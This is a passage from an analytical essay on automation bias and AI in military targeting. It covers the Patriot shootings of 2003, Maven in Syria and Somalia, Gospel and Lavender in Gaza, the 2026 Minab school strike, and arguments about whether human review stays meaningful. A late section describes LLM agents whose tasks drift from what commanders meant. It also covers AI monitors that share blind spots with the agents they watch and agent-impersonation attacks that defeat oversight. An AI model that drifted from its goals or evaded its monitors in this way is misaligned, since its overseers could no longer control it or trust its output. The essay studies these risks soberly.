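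This is reassuring for a trained image analyst doing her usual job, but less so for an officer who receives a new planning tool during a war. Ziadeh and Knoche also found that people relied more on AI when they had to predict an outcome from incomplete data, as planners do. Tired people reviewing images may look only at what the software has highlighted and miss things it has not flagged.

The effect of time pressure has been harder to establish. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, repeated the task with an AI's estimates. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown.

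The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of 560 judgements, or 7 percent, someone who started on the correct side of an important medical threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. Only 29 judgements moved from the wrong side to the correct one. A tool can therefore improve the average estimate while making some important decisions worse.

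These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in each condition, but the countdown raised the average error in those cases from 19 to 28 percentage points. Staff also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, and more experienced staff gave it less weight.

Nineteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, and some people might have changed their answers after two weeks even without AI. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which time pressure reduced reliance on machines. The finding that experts lean more on software when they have seconds to judge an image is the most likely to carry over to military work. The 7 percent figure probably won't, since it depends on the images, the threshold and how often that AI was wrong, and no opponent was trying to fool the pathologists.

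### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley, an Army psychologist with over 35 years' experience of the Patriot system, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. The Army therefore initially told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on that mode after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

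On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists what went wrong:

- Patriot's software classified objects partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado matched them.
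- The battery sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't reply, probably because of a power failure that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for another, simpler query.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture.
- The crew had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

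The crew fired, and both airmen in the Tornado died. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew had a minute, three times as long as the 20-second check considered earlier, but little independent evidence to examine. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

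As a safeguard, commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a launch, but they left the system in automatic mode. In April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The officer apparently didn't realise that the order would cause a launch. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

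*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) notes that these were two of only 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that phase of the war. The other nine hit ballistic missiles. The software tracked many other aircraft without firing, so two in 11, or 18 percent, is not the rate at which it misclassified aircraft. There was also at least one close call, when a battery locked on to an American F-16 two days after the Tornado was lost, according to SpaceNews.

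Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify objects, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. Hawley calls the result automation bias, though he puts much of the blame on the designers of the system and the training. Kahn and colleagues would separate automation bias from such institutional failures, because a crew that follows orders to trust a machine too much is carrying out a bad policy. The distinction matters for prevention because a cadet who resists wrong advice in a survey could still join a unit that drills her to fire quickly.

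Crews can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

Making the software more accurate, the obvious response to the Patriot shootings, can weaken the human check on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

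One reason is that people stop looking for errors they never see. After the shootings, an Army general described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Another is that a reviewer's doubts are more often mistaken when errors are rare. Suppose she objects to 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 5 percent of right ones:

- If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, she makes 80 correct objections and 45 mistaken ones, so 64 percent of her objections are correct.
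- If only one in 1,000 is wrong, she makes about 50 mistaken objections and will probably catch the one error. Fewer than 2 percent of her objections are correct.

In the second case, she is just as good at spotting errors, but her colleagues will see her as someone who keeps delaying good decisions. She may well start to doubt herself and stop objecting. The errors that remain may also be subtler, like the unsuitable sensors in the DASH-2 plans.

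The more accurate software is still safer in ordinary use. Even if she approved everything, only one error in 1,000 would get through, compared with 20 before. But in a contested environment, an opponent could make errors common again after the reviewer has lost the habit of looking for them.

### How well the remedies work

Training is the most popular remedy. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootings to its Patriot courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He also found that courses had not become much longer and that soldiers moved on before they were proficient.

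*Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, expects simulations and exercises to increase operators' trust in drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making airmen comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. More trust helps people who trust a reliable system too little, but it could worsen automation bias, so exercises should also show operators when the software fails.

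Evidence for showing people a system's uncertainty is mixed. The West Point cadets switched answers after 8.5 percent of recommendations from an extensively tested adviser and 4.6 percent from one still in testing. The comparison group switched at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The cadets responded sensibly, but the descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result doesn't show that such labels prevent errors. Ziadeh and Knoche found similarly mixed results for explaining how a model works, which reduced overreliance in some studies but only added to what people had to read in others.

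Asking people for their own judgement before they see the machine's has better support. Ziadeh and Knoche cite several studies in which this led to more appropriate reliance and more accurate decisions. It is only a partial remedy, because some of the pathologists and cadets switched to wrong advice even though they had all given their own answers first. It also takes time. An analyst can easily record her own label before opening the software's, but a Patriot crew learns about an incoming object from the software itself.

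Planting known errors among the recommendations could keep reviewers alert, as well as measure what they miss. If a force added 20 known errors to the 1,000 recommendations in the example above, about a quarter of the reviewer's objections would be correct instead of fewer than 2 percent, which would give her a reason to keep objecting. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended something similar for Patriot training after the shootings, with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises". This was expert advice rather than the result of a trial. Planting errors in a live targeting system would be dangerous, since a false target that the reviewer missed could lead to a real strike.

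A second reviewer helps most when she has different evidence. In the F/A-18 case, The Washington Post (2004) reported that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile. After that shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that phase of the war, so it hit no more friendly aircraft. But Hawley warns that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to get such permission. The new rule was not tested in that situation because there were no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

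## What wartime use has shown

After the Patriot shootings, Britain published an accident report that traced one error from the software's settings to the crew's decision to fire. Outsiders have no comparable report on the AI that armed forces have used in more recent wars. They rely on journalists, casualty monitors, unnamed officers and generals' testimony.

### A vehicle near the Baghdadi raid

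In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from an olive press. The US military had most of its surveillance trained on the compound, and the people watching missed the vehicle. Maven's software detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed both friends, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Katrina Manson's book first made Maven's role public in 2026.

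If this account is right, the software did what its developers wanted by finding a vehicle that people had overlooked. As with the invented pickup that sped away from a raid, detecting the vehicle revealed almost nothing about who was in it. The commander, or someone advising the commander, inferred that it was hostile.

It is unclear what else the commander saw or how long the decision took. But the link between the software and the harm is unusually direct in one respect, because the vehicle could not have been attacked unless someone or something had noticed it. Without Maven, the three men would probably have driven home, unless an analyst had spotted them a minute later.

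The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi and Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, looked at Somalia to find out whether Maven made civilian deaths more common, which one strike can't show. Maven reached Somalia's Baledogle air base in December 2017, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), which relies on Manson's reporting for the date. The analysis compares the two years before that month with the two years after. The first, second and fourth rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises findings published by Airwars and The Intercept.

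| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

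The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on small counts, about 9 of the earlier strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of the later ones (one in five). Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two proportions roughly a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. These changes could have led to more strikes, and riskier ones, without any AI. Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so it would produce the same pattern. Because it arrived within months of the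 new rules, a single before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

The result depends heavily on the starting date, and a longer baseline changes it. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives earlier Airwars data by presidency. It lists 67 US actions under Bush and Obama, with at least 59 alleged civilian deaths, and 276 during Trump's four years, with at least 134 such deaths. By that count, alleged deaths per action fell from 0.88 to 0.49. The kinds of operation probably differed too, so this comparison is no better as a test of Maven.

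Airwars and the US military also disagree about how many civilians died. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page, estimates 91 to 167 deaths from the incidents with the best evidence, while US forces have confirmed 5. In early 2020, US Africa Command still acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade. The Intercept (2020) found from internal documents that the command had tracked seven reports of civilian harm in the first half of 2019 alone. The minimums in the new analysis add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than the archived page's lower estimate of 91 for the whole campaign, so the new figures probably include some incidents with weaker evidence.

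How well the software worked in Somalia is also unknown. According to Manson, the first Maven models correctly detected fewer than 30 percent of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 percent. They may have done better in Somalia, because developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. In Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven was about 60 percent accurate overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

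Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. Manson adds that mistakes there carried less operational risk. This helps explain why the Pentagon tried immature software there, though the risk was lower for the mission, not for Somali civilians.

Shabibi concludes, fairly, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi also accepts that the data can't establish how much of the harm AI caused, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply contains no figures.

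### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel used AI in Gaza to produce far longer lists of targets. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that may belong to the enemy and recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Another system, Lavender, lists people. At one point it linked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared their testimony with The Guardian.

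Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said the targeting division used the Gospel to produce 100 targets a day in the 11-day war of May 2021, whereas it had previously produced 50 per year. He said Israel attacked about half of the new targets, which would be about 550 in total. According to other published figures, the Gospel produced only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war, so Kohavi may have been describing a peak or counting the whole division's work. Even 200 targets in 11 days is more than 100 times the earlier rate.

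A review of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, identified a flaw in the Gospel's training data. Analysts had thrown away intelligence on things they had examined and decided were not targets. The system therefore had plenty of examples of targets but lacked the examples it most needed, which were harmless buildings that had once looked suspicious. The institute's vice president hoped that Israel had since fixed this.

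The Israeli military approved the wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of its list and finding it 90 percent accurate, the officers said. One said they spent 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and contributed nothing beyond "a stamp of approval". Another argued that a junior militant wasn't worth more staff time and that the margin of error was acceptable.

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were on the list by mistake. But the published accounts don't explain how Lavender produced its results, and outsiders don't know how the military chose the sample or what it counted as correct.

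The error rate may also have mattered less than the rules for attacks. Two of the officers said that forces usually attacked low-ranking men at home with unguided bombs, which destroyed the building and killed everyone inside. As a hypothetical example, if a force made 100 such strikes using a list that was 90 percent accurate, and each strike killed three relatives, it would kill 300 relatives and 10 wrongly listed men. With a perfect list, the same number of strikes would still kill 300 relatives. A more accurate list would therefore do little to reduce civilian deaths if the permission to bomb homes stayed the same.

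The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who might be one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The denial and the testimony conflict directly over whether software judged who was a militant. They conflict less over procedure, since a directive can require an independent examination and an officer under pressure can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The six officers' testimony makes it credible that some staff worked this way, but it can't establish how many did. No public record shows how many of the listed men Israel attacked, or how many of the dead it had misidentified.

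The case that AI changed the scale of a campaign is stronger for Gaza than for Somalia. The Israeli air force ran out of targets in 2014 and again in 2021, which limited its bombing. In the war that began in October 2023, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by December, at more than twice the daily rate of 2021. Software that removed the shortage probably made this pace possible. But people decided to bomb at that pace, and the officers described strong pressure to produce more targets after the attacks of 7 October.

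### A thousand targets on the first day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. By 11 March, US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, and Israel had made more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), five people said that both militaries were using Maven.

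According to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, besides fusing intelligence, Maven identified the unit best placed to strike each target and drafted courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

Many of the 1,000 suggestions were probably sites that analysts had listed years earlier, which the software then ranked and matched to weapons. Fixed sites such as bases mostly come from a list that the United States has built up over decades, and AI mainly helps with unknown or moving targets, as Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The quality of a suggestion therefore depended on the quality of the site's record.

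### How a school stayed on the target list

One of those old records covered a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps in Minab, in southern Iran. On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school beside it. Press reports allow a partial reconstruction:

1. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school building and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
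2. In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no connection to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder takes this from the Los Angeles Times.
3. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.
4. Before the war, senior commanders received warnings about relying on old intelligence. They bypassed these out of "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the target lists, two sources told CNN. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) relays their account.
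5. The targets went onto a strike list shortly before the attack, and the military fired the missiles.

The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. The unseen note is a damaging example of lost provenance, because the correct information existed but was not attached to the record commanders used.

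The age of the imagery doesn't fully explain the error. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, so they would date from about 2019. If the fence was visible in 2016, it should have been visible in those images too. Newer pictures would have helped, but someone also had to notice the fence and the entrance and ask what they meant.

It is unclear how much checking took place before approval. US doctrine gives commanders the option of target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but no one has publicly confirmed that it ordered vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

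Albergotti writes that military lawyers would also normally scrutinise the standing list, and that reviewers would look at targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the reviewers see an anomaly, they can ask for software that compares new and old satellite images pixel by pixel. Military experts told Albergotti that it wasn't clear whether anyone had asked for it.

### People, databases or AI

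Early accounts mostly blamed people. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the strike probably reflected a human error common in wartime. A week later, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the analysts who compile target lists. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search would have found the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

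In September, Bloomberg published a different account, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. They described a cascade of preventable failures that included overreliance on AI (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists the others as flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts, including in the office responsible for protecting civilians. Erfan's headline mentions only AI, although the officials described several causes.

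These accounts can be reconciled. People created the outdated record and failed to correct it, which could have happened without AI. Reliance on AI may help explain why nobody caught the mistake in the final days, since staff who receive a ranked list with weapons already assigned may assume that someone has checked the entries. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry than Albergotti's appear to have been, so their view deserves more weight, but it is still unclear which step staff left to the software for this target.

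The argument that AI would have avoided the error is similarly incomplete, because a tool that could catch an error helps only if someone uses it for that purpose. Software that searched the web and compared satellite images might well have found the school. But the military already had an LLM and image-recognition software in Maven, and the strike still went ahead.

Speed makes bad records more dangerous only if it means they are checked less. Suppose one record in 200 is wrong in a way that matters. A force that attacks 1,000 targets in a day will hit about five wrong ones, and so will a force that attacks the same 1,000 over a month, unless it uses the extra time to check them. The "expediency" that CNN's sources described suggests that a lack of time prevented such checks in this case. But Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles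 Times that nothing justifies a command's failure to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said he had struggled to fill targeting jobs as early as 2017.

### The death toll and the unreleased report

Estimates of the number killed range from more than 150 to at least 175. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165. Later counts are lower. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives at least 157, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff. Airwars (2026) also listed at least 157 dead, with at least 95 wounded, when it updated its record in October. Torpey reports more than 150 dead, at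 least 123 of them children.

President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had carried out the attack, according to ProPublica. Within days, news organisations reported that the military's own preliminary findings pointed to a US missile. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The inquiry then slowed. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days, although the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had been with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering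 a standard intelligence review.

In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that the report had been nearly finished for months and would not come out before 3 November. That date has passed, and the report apparently has not been released.

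Public information about changes to US procedure is equally limited. Some targeting experts want software to compare target records automatically with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. This would address the failure at Minab and be inexpensive to test on existing records. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents, which is broadly in line with this proposal. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has made target vetting compulsory or connected the separate databases.

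### Threat warnings in three seconds

The clearest reported benefit from the same war was in protecting aircraft. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described the tool to a Senate committee in May 2026. On the first day of the war, his staff realised that Iranian defences were putting MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft at risk. Useful intelligence about the threats existed, but it was top secret, and many crews could receive only material classified at the lower level of secret.

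People needed 20 to 30 minutes to convert such a report and get it to a cockpit or a drone's ground station. According to Seck, a small team built AI "bots" that did this in two or three seconds, with people supervising instead of handling every step.

A gain of that size would matter to a pilot. At an assumed 300 km/h, an aircraft covers 250 metres in three seconds and 100 to 150 km in 20 to 30 minutes. With the longer delay, it could easily fly into a missile battery's range before the warning arrived.

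Mistakes also do less harm here than in targeting. A false warning usually causes an unnecessary detour, and a missed one leaves the crew no worse off than before, unless they have come to assume they are safe when they get no warning. The more unusual risk is that the software could pass on a detail that should have stayed top secret, such as how an agency obtained the report.

Conley told the senators that the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over the previous 60 days, but those data are unpublished. By then, hostile fire had brought down two US aircraft over Iran, an F-15E fighter and an A-10 attack aircraft. A low number of losses could reflect a useful tool, but it could also reflect weak Iranian defences, cautious routes or effective jamming. The team introduced the tool on the first day, so there was hardly any earlier period in the war for comparison.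 Useful evidence would include how many warnings crews received, how many were false, and how often a missile battery really was on the route a crew had abandoned.

The claim about time is much stronger than the claim about aircraft, because Conley could measure a 20-minute delay directly but could only estimate how many aircraft would otherwise have been lost.

### The missing comparison

Knowing what AI changed requires comparing what happened with what the same force would have done under the same rules without the software. None of the four bodies of evidence includes that comparison. In Somalia, the rules changed at about the same time as the software. In Gaza, the military wanted more targets and adopted a system that supplied them. In Iran, the United States used Maven from the start of the largest campaign in which it had tried such tools.

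The evidence is also skewed because outsiders can see harm from AI more easily than harm it prevented. Satellites and reporters can find a school that a missile has hit, but not one that software removed from a target list the night before. Armed forces have an incentive to skew the evidence the other way, and they can describe successes while keeping failures secret, as the treatment of Conley's tool and the Minab report illustrates.

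Individual cases can still show that a kind of failure is possible. Minab shows that a target can pass through several human checks while a correct warning about it sits in another database. The testimony about Lavender, if true, shows that a required review can shrink to 20 seconds. However many such cases are collected, they can't show how often these failures happen unless someone also counts the strikes that went right.

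A military could produce the missing comparison with little disruption. It would record whether software or a person first proposed each target, then have a separate team check a random sample before the strikes without knowing who or what had proposed them. If the team rejected a larger share of the software's targets, the software would probably be adding errors. The military could compare civilian harm afterwards in the same way. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Somalia, 14 versus 20 percent of strikes, it would need about 600 strikes in each group. US forces hit 5,500 targets in Iran in less than two weeks, so the Pentagon may already have enough cases if at least 600 of those targets were proposed without the software's help.

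## Whether machine speed defeats human review

A blind check of targets would show whether software makes more mistakes than people. Some critics object to something more basic. They argue that once software has interpreted the evidence, the person who approves the result has nothing left to review. The argument has four steps:

1. Fusing and interpreting the data largely settles which target a force attacks or which plan it adopts.
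2. Faster and more independent software moves that work from people to machines.
3. A person who approves the result at the end can't put the missing judgement back.
4. So the review isn't meaningful, however conscientious the reviewer is.

Davidovic gives the fullest version of the argument that machine speed defeats human review. She limits it to LLM agents in lethal settings, mainly those that fuse data or manage a battle, and concludes that armed forces can't justifiably use such agents in those settings for the foreseeable future. She accepts that human control can still reduce other risks, such as the recognition software on a single-use drone picking the wrong object.

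### Four features of LLM agents

Davidovic argues that the features that make agents useful are the same ones that push people out:

- Initiative lets an agent gather more evidence without asking anyone. It also lets the agent decide when to ask. Even if engineers write a rule such as "consult a person when confidence is low", the LLM interprets what the rule requires.
- Interpretation lets an agent connect a patrol's note about vehicles near a tree line at dusk with odd heat readings from the night before, and flag a threat. The officer can't easily tell why it connected them.
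- Goal-directedness lets an agent turn "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller tasks and reorder them when a new radar track appears. The tasks may drift from what the commander meant.
- Memory lets an agent treat a quiet area as dangerous because a similar pattern once came before an ambush. Two situations that look identical to an officer can then produce different recommendations, and she can't tell whether the agent knew more than she did or made a mistake.

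These features support the second step of the argument, but engineers can restrict all of them. They could write the rule for consulting a person in ordinary code, so that the agent doesn't rely on an LLM to interpret it, and erase the agent's memory between missions. Davidovic herself recommends keeping some of the controlling software independent of the LLM. Each restriction makes the agent slower or less flexible, so a force in a hurry will be tempted to remove it.

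### Evidence that never reaches the officer

Davidovic uses an analogy to answer a possible defense of these systems, that fusion only supplies information and a person still makes the decision. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the missing video is the main explanation for the mistake.

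If an agent omits evidence, an officer can be badly wrong even when she reasons perfectly from what she sees. Suppose the odds that a vehicle is a rocket launcher start at 1 to 4, or 20 percent. Four independent reports are each twice as likely if it is a launcher, and two others are each four times as likely if it is a lorry. All six together leave the odds at 1 to 4, because 2⁴ / 4² = 1. If the agent passes on only the four supporting reports, the odds become 16 to 4, and the officer will put the probability at 80 percent instead of 20.

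However, commanders have always relied on summaries that other people wrote, so this dependence can't be enough to make a review meaningless. But the reviewer does need a way to find out what the summary omits. A commander can question an analyst, and many legal systems require the police to disclose evidence that points to innocence. A force could similarly require its software to list the reports that count against its conclusion. Software that had misinterpreted a report might leave it off that list too, so the reviewer would need to see a random sample of the discarded reports as well.

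The third step therefore holds when the officer sees only the agent's summary, but it is much weaker when she has access to the discarded evidence and time to examine it.

### Judgement before deployment

People also exercise judgement when engineers design a system and testers decide whether it is good enough. Davidovic accepts that people needn't make every decision along the way, but she doubts that this early judgement is enough for an agent that keeps rewriting its own tasks.

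Testing is most informative when the system stays the same afterwards. To be 95 percent confident that an agent makes a particular serious error less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 cases without that error, which they could run in a simulator. But Vasankari notes that updating a model invalidates earlier assurance, or at least calls for new tests, and an agent's memory can change its behaviour between updates.

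US policy makes this harder. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its officials to make the latest AI models deployable within 30 days of public release. It also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that aren't set by law. If a new model came out every month, testers would have to run 100 of those 3,000 cases every day.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's procedure for buying software to a hypothetical targeting program. It finds plenty of general guidance on responsible AI, but no fixed check, before the program moves from planning to execution, that meaningful human oversight is technically possible. Design and testing could show whether it is, but the procedure doesn't ensure that they do.

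### Software that supervises software

People could instead supervise the process while it runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it "impossible by construction" for people to approve each action an agent takes on a long task. It recommends that they set goals and check overall results for routine work, watch for exceptions when the stakes are higher, and approve individual decisions only when the stakes are highest.

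Another AI system could do the close monitoring. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one case in 100, and a monitoring agent misses 10 percent of those errors. One case in 1,000 then has an undetected serious error. But if both agents run on the same LLM, they may be prone to the same mistakes. If the monitor misses half of the errors for that reason and 10 percent of the rest, it misses 55 percent in total, and 5.5 cases in 1,000 have an undetected serious error.

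Davidovic also objects that the person who supervises the monitor is judging whether the software is performing as expected, not whether a particular building is a lawful target. This seems right, but it matters less if the purpose of review is safety rather than responsibility, because a good monitor could save lives even if nobody could identify the person who judged the target.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents for the Brazilian armed forces in which a person must approve anything that could affect weapons. The system would show the officer the chain of evidence behind each recommendation. Braga and colleagues warn that agents become less reliable on long tasks and that, without safeguards, attacks in which one agent impersonates another can succeed up to 100 percent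 of the time. A monitoring agent would also be a target for such attacks.

The design is still only a proposal. Braga and colleagues propose testing it in a simulated exercise and measuring, among other things, how long people take to approve recommendations and how often they overrule them. A low overrule rate could mean either that the recommendations were good or that nobody was checking them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of approvals and requiring written reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

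### The comparison with real people

Someone could accept all four steps and still favour the software, because unaided people make mistakes too. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges critics who object to autonomous weapons because machines lack human qualities. Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, goes further in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that well-designed autonomous weapons can make the use of force more ethical.

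Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, takes a similar view. He said in July 2026 that if AI becomes better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it", provided the force can be confident that it is better. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reports that Kendall wants the machine to start out better than people at their best, and that he notes it would never be tired or afraid. His example was a rifle range where a soldier decides whether to shoot at pop-up targets. Software might well be perfect there, but testers at a range also know which answer was right, while nobody may ever find out who was inside a pickup that was struck.

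Vasankari finds it paradoxical that a force will deploy such a machine only if it seems more reliable than people, and then ask people to catch its errors. An operator who distrusts the machine too much loses its advantage, while one who trusts it too much becomes a "surrogate scapegoat" when it fails. Vasankari suggests that the operator support the machine by considering whether she has information it lacks.

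Overruling software only on the basis of outside information could work better than general suspicion. Suppose software mislabels 2 percent of vehicles and an analyst mislabels 5 percent. If she overrules the software whenever she disagrees, the final labels are all hers, so 5 percent are wrong. Suppose instead that she overrules it only when she has outside information, such as a call from a patrol, and that this corrects a quarter of its errors without adding any. Then 1.5 percent of the final labels are wrong.

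This approach changes what the reviewer does, but she still needs time and outside information to do it well. The public record of recent wars doesn't contain the comparison needed to support the claim that the software is better.

### The case for speed

Kendall put the military argument bluntly in December 2023, while still in office: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." He added that people could supervise but would lose if they tried to intervene, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*.

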